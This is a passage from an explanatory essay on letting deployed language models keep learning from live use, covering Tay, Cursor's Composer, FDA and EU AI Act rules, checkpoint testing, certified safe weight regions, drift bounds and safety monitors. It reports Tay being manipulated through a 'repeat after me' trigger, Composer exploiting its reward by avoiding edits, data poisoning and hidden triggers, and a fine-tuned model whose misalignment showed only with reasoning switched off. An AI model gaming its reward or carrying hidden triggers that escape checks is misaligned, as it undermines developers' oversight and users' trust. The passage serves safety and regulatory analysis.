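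Some of Tay's offensive tweets required no learning. According to CNN, Tay would repeat whatever users typed after "repeat after me". The security blog flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* concludes that Tay was "backdoored, not turned". That can't be the whole explanation, since a press report in the AI Incident Database includes offensive remarks that nobody had asked Tay to repeat. But Tay might have produced those from stored phrases, from the public data Microsoft had originally trained it on, or from the wording of the question, so we can't tell from the tweets alone whether its weights had changed.

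Tay shows the risk of letting strangers influence what a company's chatbot says. It is poor evidence that updating a model's weights without checking the updates first will fail, because nobody outside Microsoft can be sure that Tay's weights were updated in this way.

### Shared updates and separate ones

Cursor's record shows that a company can improve a deployed model by repeatedly training it on live use, which rules out the strongest form of the technical view. It also shows that at least one large business will do this when the product suits it. But Goedecke's narrower claim, that the hard part is getting updates to improve a model without supervision, holds up quite well, because Cursor's engineers designed the reward, watched for strange behaviour and fixed the reward when Composer exploited it.

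Programming is also an unusually favourable field for retraining on live use. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, and the user has a practical reason to reject bad work. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer tasks and users check on them less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. In many other jobs, such as giving medical or financial advice, the consequences of a bad answer may not appear for months.

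Training a separate model for each customer would be harder because each customer supplies so little data. Suppose an update needs 2 billion tokens and each programmer generates a million in five hours. Two thousand programmers would supply enough in five hours, but a company with 50 would need 200 working hours, or about five weeks. It might need less data if it trained only an adapter, or if its staff's feedback was more consistent than the public's. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but they report no results. Trajectory's customers already have models of this kind, but there is no published measurement of how much those models learn or whether they keep improving after the first few updates.

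## What the law requires of systems that keep learning

A company that could reliably update its models might still keep them frozen if the law made each update slow or expensive. Makers of medical devices faced this problem before chatbot developers did, because they may need a regulator's permission to change a product as well as to sell it.

### Medical devices

In medical software, a locked algorithm never changes with use, while an adaptive algorithm does. Locked algorithms fit the usual approval process because doctors use the same version that the regulator examined. If every change to an adaptive algorithm needed a new application, a company whose software could improve each month would have to apply every month or give up most of the improvements.

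The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. The maker can then introduce the planned changes without applying again.

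Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. In its plan, the company might promise to retrain the software every three months on scans from new hospitals, test each new version on 2,000 scans set aside for that purpose, and release it only if it finds at least 92% of the strokes in them. The company would also have to consider in the plan what could go wrong, such as the software improving on one make of scanner and getting worse on another. If the company later wanted the software to find tumours too, the plan would not cover that. The guidance includes a flowchart for working out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

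A maker doesn't have to use a plan. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities. But a plan means the maker files fewer applications, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests that it may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

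A device with a plan may not learn from the patients it is used on. The stroke company retrains its software in its own offices and tests each version before releasing it to hospitals, so the algorithm stays locked between updates. Counting approved plans would therefore overstate how many devices learn in use.

The FDA's approach works best when the maker knows in advance what its product will learn. That is realistic for software that does one job and can be checked against right answers. The developer of a general-purpose assistant would struggle to write a plan for what it will learn, because much of the appeal of continual learning is that the model would learn things nobody had listed.

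### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also allows for systems that keep learning. Its definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants or assessing students. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that develops it) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

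A system must be assessed again after a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definition of this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to systems that "continue to learn" are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that time.

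This resembles the FDA's plan, except that often no regulator has to approve it. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and education, the European Commission's *Article 43* has providers assess their own systems without an outside body. A recruitment software company could therefore set limits on what its system may learn and judge for itself whether they are acceptable, though authorities could later challenge its judgement.

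CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring system on the last twelve months of applications. Retraining may make the system slightly better or worse at judging particular groups of people. CERRE, a think tank whose paper had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, treats this as a grey area. Much depends on what the provider anticipated. If its assessment allowed for women to make up between 45% and 55% of the shortlist, a drop from 50% to 47% after an update would be within that range, but a drop to 43% would not.

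CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but leaves more room for later changes. If a new assessment becomes necessary, under EU guidance on product rules the provider need not repeat tests on aspects the modification did not affect. That saves a lot of work when an engineer replaces one part of a machine. It may save much less after a weight update, because training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on another.

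The Act also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased decisions become its training data. Suppose a biased hiring system selects 30 people from one group and 10 from an equally able second group, and half of those hired from each group do well in the job. The system then has 15 examples of success from the first group and 5 from the second. If it learns to look for people who resemble past successes, it may favour the first group more strongly next time. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* explains that if a high-risk system keeps learning, its provider should design it to minimise this risk. A frozen system can be just as biased, but its own decisions don't increase its bias.

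An update that stays within its plan can also cause problems in another system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The alarm system sets its thresholds partly from the first system's risk rating. When the first system's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, the ratings change. The alarms may then become less reliable without any change to the alarm system itself, even if both makers have followed the rules for their own products.

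These requirements are not yet in force because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and education. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the National Law Review gives the date as 2 August 2028.

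One transitional rule gives companies a reason to leave older systems alone. A high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, that is already on the market when the requirements begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Retraining on similar data may not count as a significant design change, but adding the ability to learn from users very likely would.

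### General-purpose models

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. This part doesn't require a conformity assessment, so it has no exception to spare models that keep learning from repeating one. CERRE notes that the test for substantial modification compares a system with an assessed baseline, which general-purpose systems generally lack.

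Their developers must instead keep technical documentation up to date, including how they trained and tested the model and the results of those tests. This takes modest effort for a company with a few releases a year. A company that produced a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, would have about 1,750 a year and would presumably need to automate much of the paperwork.

Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for this category if its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and each update takes another 10²¹. If the updates count towards the total, the model would reach the threshold after 1,000 of them, or about seven months at Cursor's pace. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or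 of learning that it would. Continual learning could therefore move a model into the stricter category through many small updates.

Companies that adapt someone else's model may also be unsure when it becomes a new one. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), which predates the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, criticized the Act for not specifying how much fine-tuning this takes. It also questioned how a business could realistically track whether its model had become a new one. Tracking this would be even harder if the model changed every night.

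The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of models with systemic risk can show that they are meeting their duties. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. They run fairly light evaluations (which can be automated) at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain time or amount of training. They also monitor the model after release. If these checks raise concerns, they look more closely or do a full risk assessment.

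Developers must always complete a full assessment before a model first goes on sale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the same process applies before a significant update. Developers don't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. They must review their whole approach at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a material change in how they develop models could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable.

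A signatory could therefore let a model learn between evaluations, as long as the changes stayed small. But small changes add up, as they did when Composer gradually edited less. Evaluations at fixed intervals would be more likely to catch this than a rule that applied only to significant updates.

Training on live use also makes it harder to separate developing a product from selling it. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE says it is unclear how this applies when a company tries a new version on some of its users, as many do. Providers of high-risk systems have a regulated procedure for such tests, but there seems to be no equivalent for general-purpose models. A company whose model constantly trained on customers' reactions would always face this uncertainty.

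### When customers change the model

Under California's SB 53, as under the EU's systemic-risk rules, whether a model is regulated depends on how much computing was used to train it. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that continual learning would make such thresholds less reliable. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do when it leaves the developer, and a weaker one if the model gains abilities afterwards. If each person's use changed their copy, there would be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend thinks this could be the "nail in the coffin" for rules that regulate particular models.

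Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning would also make audits before release less reliable, because a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory might unintentionally add to a model's dangerous abilities by using it. Some scholars would rather regulate the companies that develop AI than each model they release. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning would weaken that approach too, because important changes could happen after the developer had finished its work.

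It would also be harder to decide who should pay when a model causes harm. In his main example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's use of it gradually and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but may have had no way of noticing it. The developer understands models far better but did not make this one discriminate. The software company is somewhere in between, and it chose to put a general tool into an industry with particular risks.

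Wilf-Townsend says that the companies that know most about advanced models currently also control what those models can do, which makes them the obvious parties to hold responsible. If users could permanently change a model, they would take over some of that control without the expertise. He finds the question easier when a user deliberately trains a model to break the law, and thinks there is a strong case for holding that user responsible. Even then, the user may be hard to find or have no money, and a court would still have to decide how much responsibility belongs to the developer who made the model so easy to change.

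The AI Act settles part of this for high-risk systems. As CERRE explains, anyone other than the original provider who makes a substantial modification to such a system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This rule makes sense for the software company, which retrained the model on purpose, but it fits the insurance agent badly. If ordinary use counts as modification, a small agency could acquire duties it has no means of fulfilling. If it doesn't, the original provider may be responsible for changes it never saw. These duties are owed to regulators, so they don't determine who compensates a client.

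The problems Wilf-Townsend describes are most serious when each customer has separate weights that change without being tested. They mostly disappear when everyone shares one set of weights and the developer approves each checkpoint, because the developer still knows the model and controls it. His argument therefore gives a cautious company good reason to avoid unapproved updates, but it doesn't give the company a good reason to avoid nightly updates that it tests and approves first.

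He expects pressure to monitor models continuously as they learn, perhaps including each user's copy, or to limit how developers allow models to change. Monitoring individual copies could mean inspecting what people had taught them, which he warns would raise privacy concerns. He calls all this speculative, since continual learning may never arrive or may prove harmless.

### Whether the law explains freezing

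None of these rules bans continual learning, though the EU's high-risk rules come closest to banning learning without planned limits. From December 2027, a company whose hiring system learned this way would need a new assessment whenever an unforeseen change affected compliance, and without testing it might not know of the change. The EU rules allow learning within planned limits, as US rules do for medical devices with an approved plan. For general-purpose models, the law mainly adds the cost of testing, documentation and legal advice.

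The law also cannot be the reason developers began freezing models. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, when ChatGPT had already been running on frozen models for well over a year. Developers could see the Act coming, but the Act they expected included an exception for systems that continue to learn.

The law could still help to keep models frozen. Even if a large developer's model falls under the lighter rules, the developer has to consider insurers, hospitals and employers who might use it in high-risk work. Those customers may have to plan and document changes, which gives them a legal as well as a practical reason to prefer named versions. But many other uses, such as ordinary programming, fall outside the high-risk categories, and a developer with a working method could start there. Cursor already retrains its models on live use in programming. If the law were the main obstacle,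 we would expect many more products like Cursor's in lightly regulated fields and few in hospitals or recruitment, but general-purpose chatbots don't learn continually in either kind of field.

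## What an update method must achieve to run safely

Both the FDA and the EU's AI Act let a company change a product in ways it has declared in advance. To do that honestly, the company needs evidence that an update changed what it was supposed to and nothing else. A developer not covered by either rule would want the same evidence before letting a model learn from its users.

A safe update method must meet seven requirements. The model must keep its old abilities, and it must keep behaving safely even when someone attacks it. Poisoned data must do little harm, and the reward must measure what the developer wants. The model must stay close to the version that evaluators tested, and it must not reveal one customer's information to another. If something goes wrong, the developer must be able to find the update responsible and undo it.

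### Testing every checkpoint

A developer that produces a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, produces 1,752 in a year. Suppose each one scores 0.1% lower on some test than the one before. If the developer compares each checkpoint only with its predecessor, it will attribute each small drop to chance and approve them all. By the end of the year, the model's score will have fallen to about 17% of the original (0.999¹⁷⁵² ≈ 0.17).

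The developer should therefore also compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference, such as the version that passed the full safety evaluation. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the model would have lost nearly 10% of the reference score, which a test of a thousand questions would probably show. Comparing each checkpoint with its predecessor still helps show when a sudden fault appeared. The developer also has to keep comparing against the first reference after approving later versions. If it chose a new reference every month and allowed a 5% loss each time, the model could fall to 54% of its original score in a year without breaking the rule.

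Rare harms are harder to measure. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the prompts in a safety test, and the developer wants to know if an update has doubled the rate to 0.2%. The number of prompts it needs is roughly:

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 0.001 and p₁ is 0.002. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives a 5% chance of rejecting a sound checkpoint, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching one whose rate has doubled. The test then needs about 8,000 prompts per update, or 14 million a year, assuming the developer already knows the original rate exactly.

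On average, a sound checkpoint would give 8 harmful answers and a bad one 16, but by chance either can produce a count typical of the other. Over a year of sound updates, the developer would wrongly reject about 88. It would also approve one in five updates that doubled the rate of harmful answers. To cut wrong rejections to about one a year without approving more bad updates, the developer would have to test each update on nearly 20,000 prompts.

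A company like Cursor could easily generate 14 million answers a year, since its Tab model handles far more requests than that every day. Judging the answers is harder because people can't read them all. If an automated judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it would add about 80 false alarms to the 8 real cases. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 9 from one test to the next, more than the 8 extra harmful answers the developer is looking for.

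Researchers can sometimes prove limits on a judge's errors. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this for fine-tuned safety judges with up to 8 billion weights. But its guarantees apply only to text from the same source as the examples used to certify the judge, and changing the model that writes the text counts as changing the source. Strictly speaking, each update to the main model therefore puts its answers outside the judge's guarantee.

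Small safety tests fall far short of the precision in this example. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how small a change in behaviour such tests can detect. He had two open models answer every question twice to see how much the results varied when nothing had changed. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest change he could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. With 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources than its task needed, each in six different wordings, it was about 3 points at best. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, so adding questions would have helped much more than using a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

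### A region of safe weights

A developer could test less if it could prove in advance that an update would do no harm. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) attempts this by finding a region of weights in which every model meets a chosen standard, then keeping all later training inside it.

For example, the two-weight network that starts at (1, 1) answers the old question with the sum of its weights, which is 2. Suppose the developer will accept any answer from 1.5 to 2.5. If each weight stays between 0.75 and 1.25, the sum stays between 1.5 and 2.5, so every pair of weights in this box is safe.

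Training on the new question, whose right answer is 3, would raise the first weight to 3. The software moves it back to the nearest permitted value, 1.25. The network's answer to the old question is now 2.25, which is acceptable, but its answer to the new one is only 1.25. With weights of 3 and −1, the network would have answered both questions correctly, but no safe box can contain both that pair and the starting point, because it would also contain (3, 1), which gives 4 for the old question. The framework allows regions with slanted sides, which could include more combinations like 3 and −1.

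For a larger network, the software gives every weight a lower and an upper limit and carries both through the layers to find the worst possible output. This takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. To find a useful box, the software expands it while penalising any expansion that could take accuracy below the required minimum. The largest boxes were not the most useful, because most of their size came from weights that made little difference, while the weights that mattered for the next task could hardly move. The researchers therefore saved boxes at several stages and chose among them during later training.

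If the model learns several tasks, its weights must stay where all the boxes overlap, so each task leaves less room to learn the next. A developer that has kept some old data can calculate a new box around the current weights. The developer must also allow for having tested the models on only a sample. If the worst model in a box gets 90% of 1,000 held-out examples right, the paper's formula subtracts √(ln 20 ÷ 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, to give a minimum accuracy of 86.1% with 95% confidence.

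The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method, because the software limits the weights whatever change training would make. Even an attacker who controlled all the new data could not push accuracy on the protected task below the minimum. This protects against poisoning far better than a filter can, but it covers only the property the developer chose, on the kind of data used to certify it. A hidden trigger that never appears in that data could still work. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the model learns anything, since a method that never changes the weights would satisfy it.

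Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a tiny image network, with two convolutional layers and one further layer, and on the final part of a larger one. In their language experiments, they trained a single layer to classify text from the outputs of models made by OpenAI and other companies, and left those models unchanged. One such layer learned to recognise hate speech from one dataset and then from five others, with a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the first. In a deep network, the worst-case limits become so loose that the early layers may be allowed almost no change, so this experiment is far from certifying updates to a whole chatbot.

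The guarantee can also leave little room for learning. In one experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on a second task averaged only 20% with the basic method, but 73% when the researchers used a sample of the second task's data to decide which weights should be free to change. A developer that knows what its model will learn next could do the same, but continual learning is attractive partly because it doesn't require knowing this in advance.

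*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a similar box to reinforcement learning and moves the weights back inside after every training step. *In-Cell Learning* instead confines updates so that the compressed 4-bit file a developer has released stays the same while the model learns. The developer can then easily return to the released model. But a model that has learned something must answer some questions differently, so the old test results may no longer apply even though the file is unchanged.

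### Declaring what an update may change

A weaker guarantee already works on much larger models. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) describes a method in which a developer states before training which inputs an update may affect, such as medical questions. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of this statement so that it can't quietly change the statement later. After training, the old and new models answer the same live questions, and software counts how often their answers differ outside the declared area, without needing to know which answers are right.

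The count continues until there is enough evidence that the rate of change is below a limit, such as 5%. This requires a statistical test that stays valid when the results are checked repeatedly. In a simulation, a developer recalculated an ordinary bound after every five questions and stopped as soon as it fell below the limit. This procedure wrongly approved 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

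Ordinary updates change a model's answers well outside their declared areas. After medical training, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model changed 9.9% of its answers to non-medical questions. Its average accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, so a developer checking only that average would have seen an improvement. After another update taught it to file science and technology news under business, the model changed 21.8% of its answers to questions unrelated to classifying news, partly because it had learned to prefer the letter that stood for "business".

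The remedy resembles the distillation methods that reduce forgetting. While the new model trains, a penalty keeps its answers to ordinary, unlabeled questions close to the old model's. This cut the news update's unwanted changes to 1.6% and kept its intended effect. Updates trained this way, including those to a model with 72 billion weights, usually passed the 5% test after a few hundred to a few thousand questions. The method did less well with Mistral's 7-billion-weight model, and it removed part of the Qwen model's small improvement in medicine.

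Usama and Qadir also applied four updates in a row. Outside all the declared areas, ordinary training changed 19.0% of the original Qwen model's answers and 41.1% of a Llama model's. Training with the penalty changed 4.3% and 5.8%. Adding up the limits for the four updates guaranteed only that these changes were below 12.0% and 17.6%. Comparing the final models directly with the originals lowered the limits to 5.2% and 6.8%. If each update had a separate limit of 5%, the total would reach 100% after 20 updates, or just over four days at Cursor's pace. This is another reason to keep a fixed reference.

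These results apply to multiple-choice questions and similar decisions. In open-ended chat, grouping users' requests into different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies, because of small rounding differences in the calculation. No update passed the test in open-ended chat. A 5% limit is also much too loose to show whether harmful answers have risen from 0.1% to 0.2%.

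A developer must also control the errors that build up over many decisions about which updates to accept. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. If software accepts every change that scores higher on a validation test, some will have scored higher by luck, or because the same questions influenced many earlier choices. On average, 45.59% of the changes accepted this way made the agent worse. A stricter rule, which spreads a fixed allowance for errors over all the rounds and corrects for reused questions, reduced this to 2.78%. Developers could probably use a similar rule for new checkpoints, but Gao and colleagues didn't test it on weight changes. The rule is also based on average scores, which can rise while a rare harm gets worse.

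The method in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) allots a smaller part of its error allowance to each successive change, so that changes can continue indefinitely, and it rejects doubtful changes. The paper doesn't prove the combined system safe, because the system that proposes changes may learn to exploit weaknesses in the test. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that general guarantees about learning survive self-modification only if there is a limit on how complex the system's model can become. A method that kept adding weights for new tasks would eventually need such a limit.

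### The Oxford proposals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several ways to govern models that learn in use, but says none is fully developed. One is a drift bound, which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moved too far from its tested state. Choosing how to measure that distance is difficult. Distance between weights is a poor guide, because refusals can hold steady for a while as the weights change and then suddenly collapse.

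Changes in the model's answers are a better measure. Across 256 trained models, Usama and Qadir found that the number of unwanted changes had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the KL divergence between the old and new models outside the declared area. A developer could calculate this divergence during training and discard poor candidates before a full test. A drift bound is therefore already practical for multiple-choice work. For chat, the bound would need a measure that excludes harmless differences in wording but detects changes in what the model will or won't do.

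Update logs, which record what a model learned and when, are easier to introduce. If the developer also saves every checkpoint, it can find the source of a lasting fault by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Searching a year's 1,752 checkpoints this way takes at most 11 tests. For a model with a trillion 1-byte weights, those checkpoints take up about 1.75 petabytes, which a large developer could afford to store. The search works less well for faults that develop gradually, and it identifies only the batch responsible, not the conversation.

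Undoing the fault is harder than finding it. Suppose a developer learns at checkpoint 1,000 that something went wrong at checkpoint 900. It can restore checkpoint 899 at once, but it then loses three weeks of useful learning. It could repeat the later updates without the bad data if it had kept the rest of the data, but keeping it may conflict with promises to delete users' conversations. In on-policy training, the faulty model also generated the later data, so repeating the updates may bring back some of the fault.

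It would be better to stop a bad lesson before it reaches the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests holding back each update until a monitor has approved the output behind it, and says this should not greatly reduce the model's ability. The check would block lessons from answers the monitor recognised as bad, but not bad lessons learned across conversations that each looked harmless.

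The Oxford initiative also proposes separating stable components, which would hold safe behaviour, from plastic ones, which would learn. Freezing the safety component isn't enough, because it can still behave differently if the changing part sends it different inputs. A stricter design would send a question to the updated model only if it fell within the declared area, and send everything else to the original. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, this prevented all unwanted changes by construction. But the program that sorted the questions recognised only 63% to 77% of those that belonged to the declared area, and the design lost 10% to 25% of the intended improvement. A company adding one clear task might accept that loss, but sorting questions would be difficult for an assistant that learned a little about everything.

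Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behaviour as it changed, instead of approving it once. Automated tests could support this, but expert red-teaming is too slow for a five-hour update cycle. A developer could run quick tests on every checkpoint and a full evaluation every few months, or whenever the quick tests showed too much drift. The developer would also have to keep the test questions out of the training data.

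The most ambitious proposal is to check whether the mechanisms inside a model that produce safe behaviour are still there. The Oxford initiative suggests checking perhaps 50 internal features that produce refusals, instead of sampling from an enormous range of prompts. It hopes such checks could run on every batch and detect damage before behaviour changes. Peng and colleagues already track features active during refusals, though only to restrain a single round of fine-tuning. Most methods for finding such features describe a fixed model, but a feature's role may change as the model learns.

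Kaplan gives some evidence that internal checks can reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. He fine-tuned a 9-billion-weight model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, he could not distinguish its behaviour on the resource-seeking questions from that of a model trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. Readings of its internal state shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice increased. A developer that tested only with reasoning on would have approved the model, and the problem would have appeared when a customer turned reasoning off to save money.

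There is less evidence that internal checks give an early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) took internal readings every 10 training steps in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. According to Kaplan, the readings distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly, but the change appeared in them at about the same time as in the models' answers.

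### Requirements and remaining gaps

The table lists a possible test for each requirement. To test confidentiality, a developer could plant invented secrets in one customer's conversations and try to extract them from another customer's account.

| Requirement | Test | Best current evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old abilities survive | Compare each checkpoint with its predecessor and a fixed reference | Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation kept earlier skills while a 7-billion-weight model learned three in a row | Hundreds of updates to a much larger model |
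| Safe behaviour survives attack | Send thousands of harmful requests, some disguised, with reasoning on and off | Alssum and colleagues' replay method kept unsafe answers to 0.5% after one harmless update | Long sequences, rare harms, and misbehaviour that doesn't involve harmful requests |
| Poisoning does little harm | Plant harmful examples and hidden triggers, then look for their effects | Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues guarantee one chosen property whatever the new data | Whole language models, and triggers that nobody thinks to test |
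| The reward is sound | Track behaviour that the reward doesn't measure | Jackson and colleagues found and closed two loopholes | Faults that nobody is tracking, and jobs with slow feedback |
| Drift is limited | Count changed answers outside the declared area, compared with the original model | Usama and Qadir certified a 5% limit on models of up to 72 billion weights | Open-ended chat, and harms much rarer than 5% |
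| Customers' information stays confidential | Try to extract planted secrets from another account | Notes and separate adapters can keep customers' data apart | Shared weights, where a failed attempt doesn't prove that a secret is safe |
| The developer can trace and undo an update | Introduce a known fault, then find and remove it | OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours | Removing one lesson and keeping what came after it |

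Differentially private training methods limit how much any one person's data can affect a model's weights. This could help keep the data confidential, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn something useful that only one person had told it.

### What gated and ungated updates can do now

A developer that uses gated updates can already meet several of these requirements reasonably well. It can test each checkpoint for lost abilities and weakened refusals, compare it with a fixed reference, and return to an earlier version. Tools for this are becoming easier to use. *SafeTune* (2026), for example, combines seven safety benchmarks with methods for repairing a fine-tuned model. In jobs with clear decisions, such as sorting insurance claims, the developer can also limit changes outside the declared area.

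Gating only partly protects against a faulty reward, as Cursor found when Composer learned to avoid edits. It is also weak against hidden triggers. Confidentiality depends more on what enters the training data and who shares the weights than on gating.

Ungated updates can't meet any requirement that changes be tested before users see them. The developer could test a copy of the model once a day, but by the time the results arrived, people would be using a different version. A fault that appeared at a random time would affect users for an average of 12 hours before the next test began. Undoing an update would also be harder, because a service with a million conversations a day can't save a full copy of the weights after each one.

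Some safeguards work without a gate. A customer can detach an adapter that has gone wrong, but only after noticing the problem. A certified region of weights is more promising, because the software can keep the model inside it after every training step without testing each new version. If researchers could find such regions for large language models and define the important kinds of safe behaviour precisely enough to certify them, a developer could allow ungated updates with a guarantee of that behaviour. So far, they can do this only for small networks and single layers, and only for properties as simple as accuracy on one dataset.

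*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes one way companies could get around the problem, but leaves open how likely they are to do so. Unless open-source competition or regulation pushes them to do otherwise, they might keep models that learn without limits mostly for their own use and share them only with highly trusted partners. Everyone else would get frequent snapshots, released about as fast as the companies could evaluate them. Each snapshot would have to pass evaluation before release, but the companies' own staff would still be working with a model that had changed since its last test.
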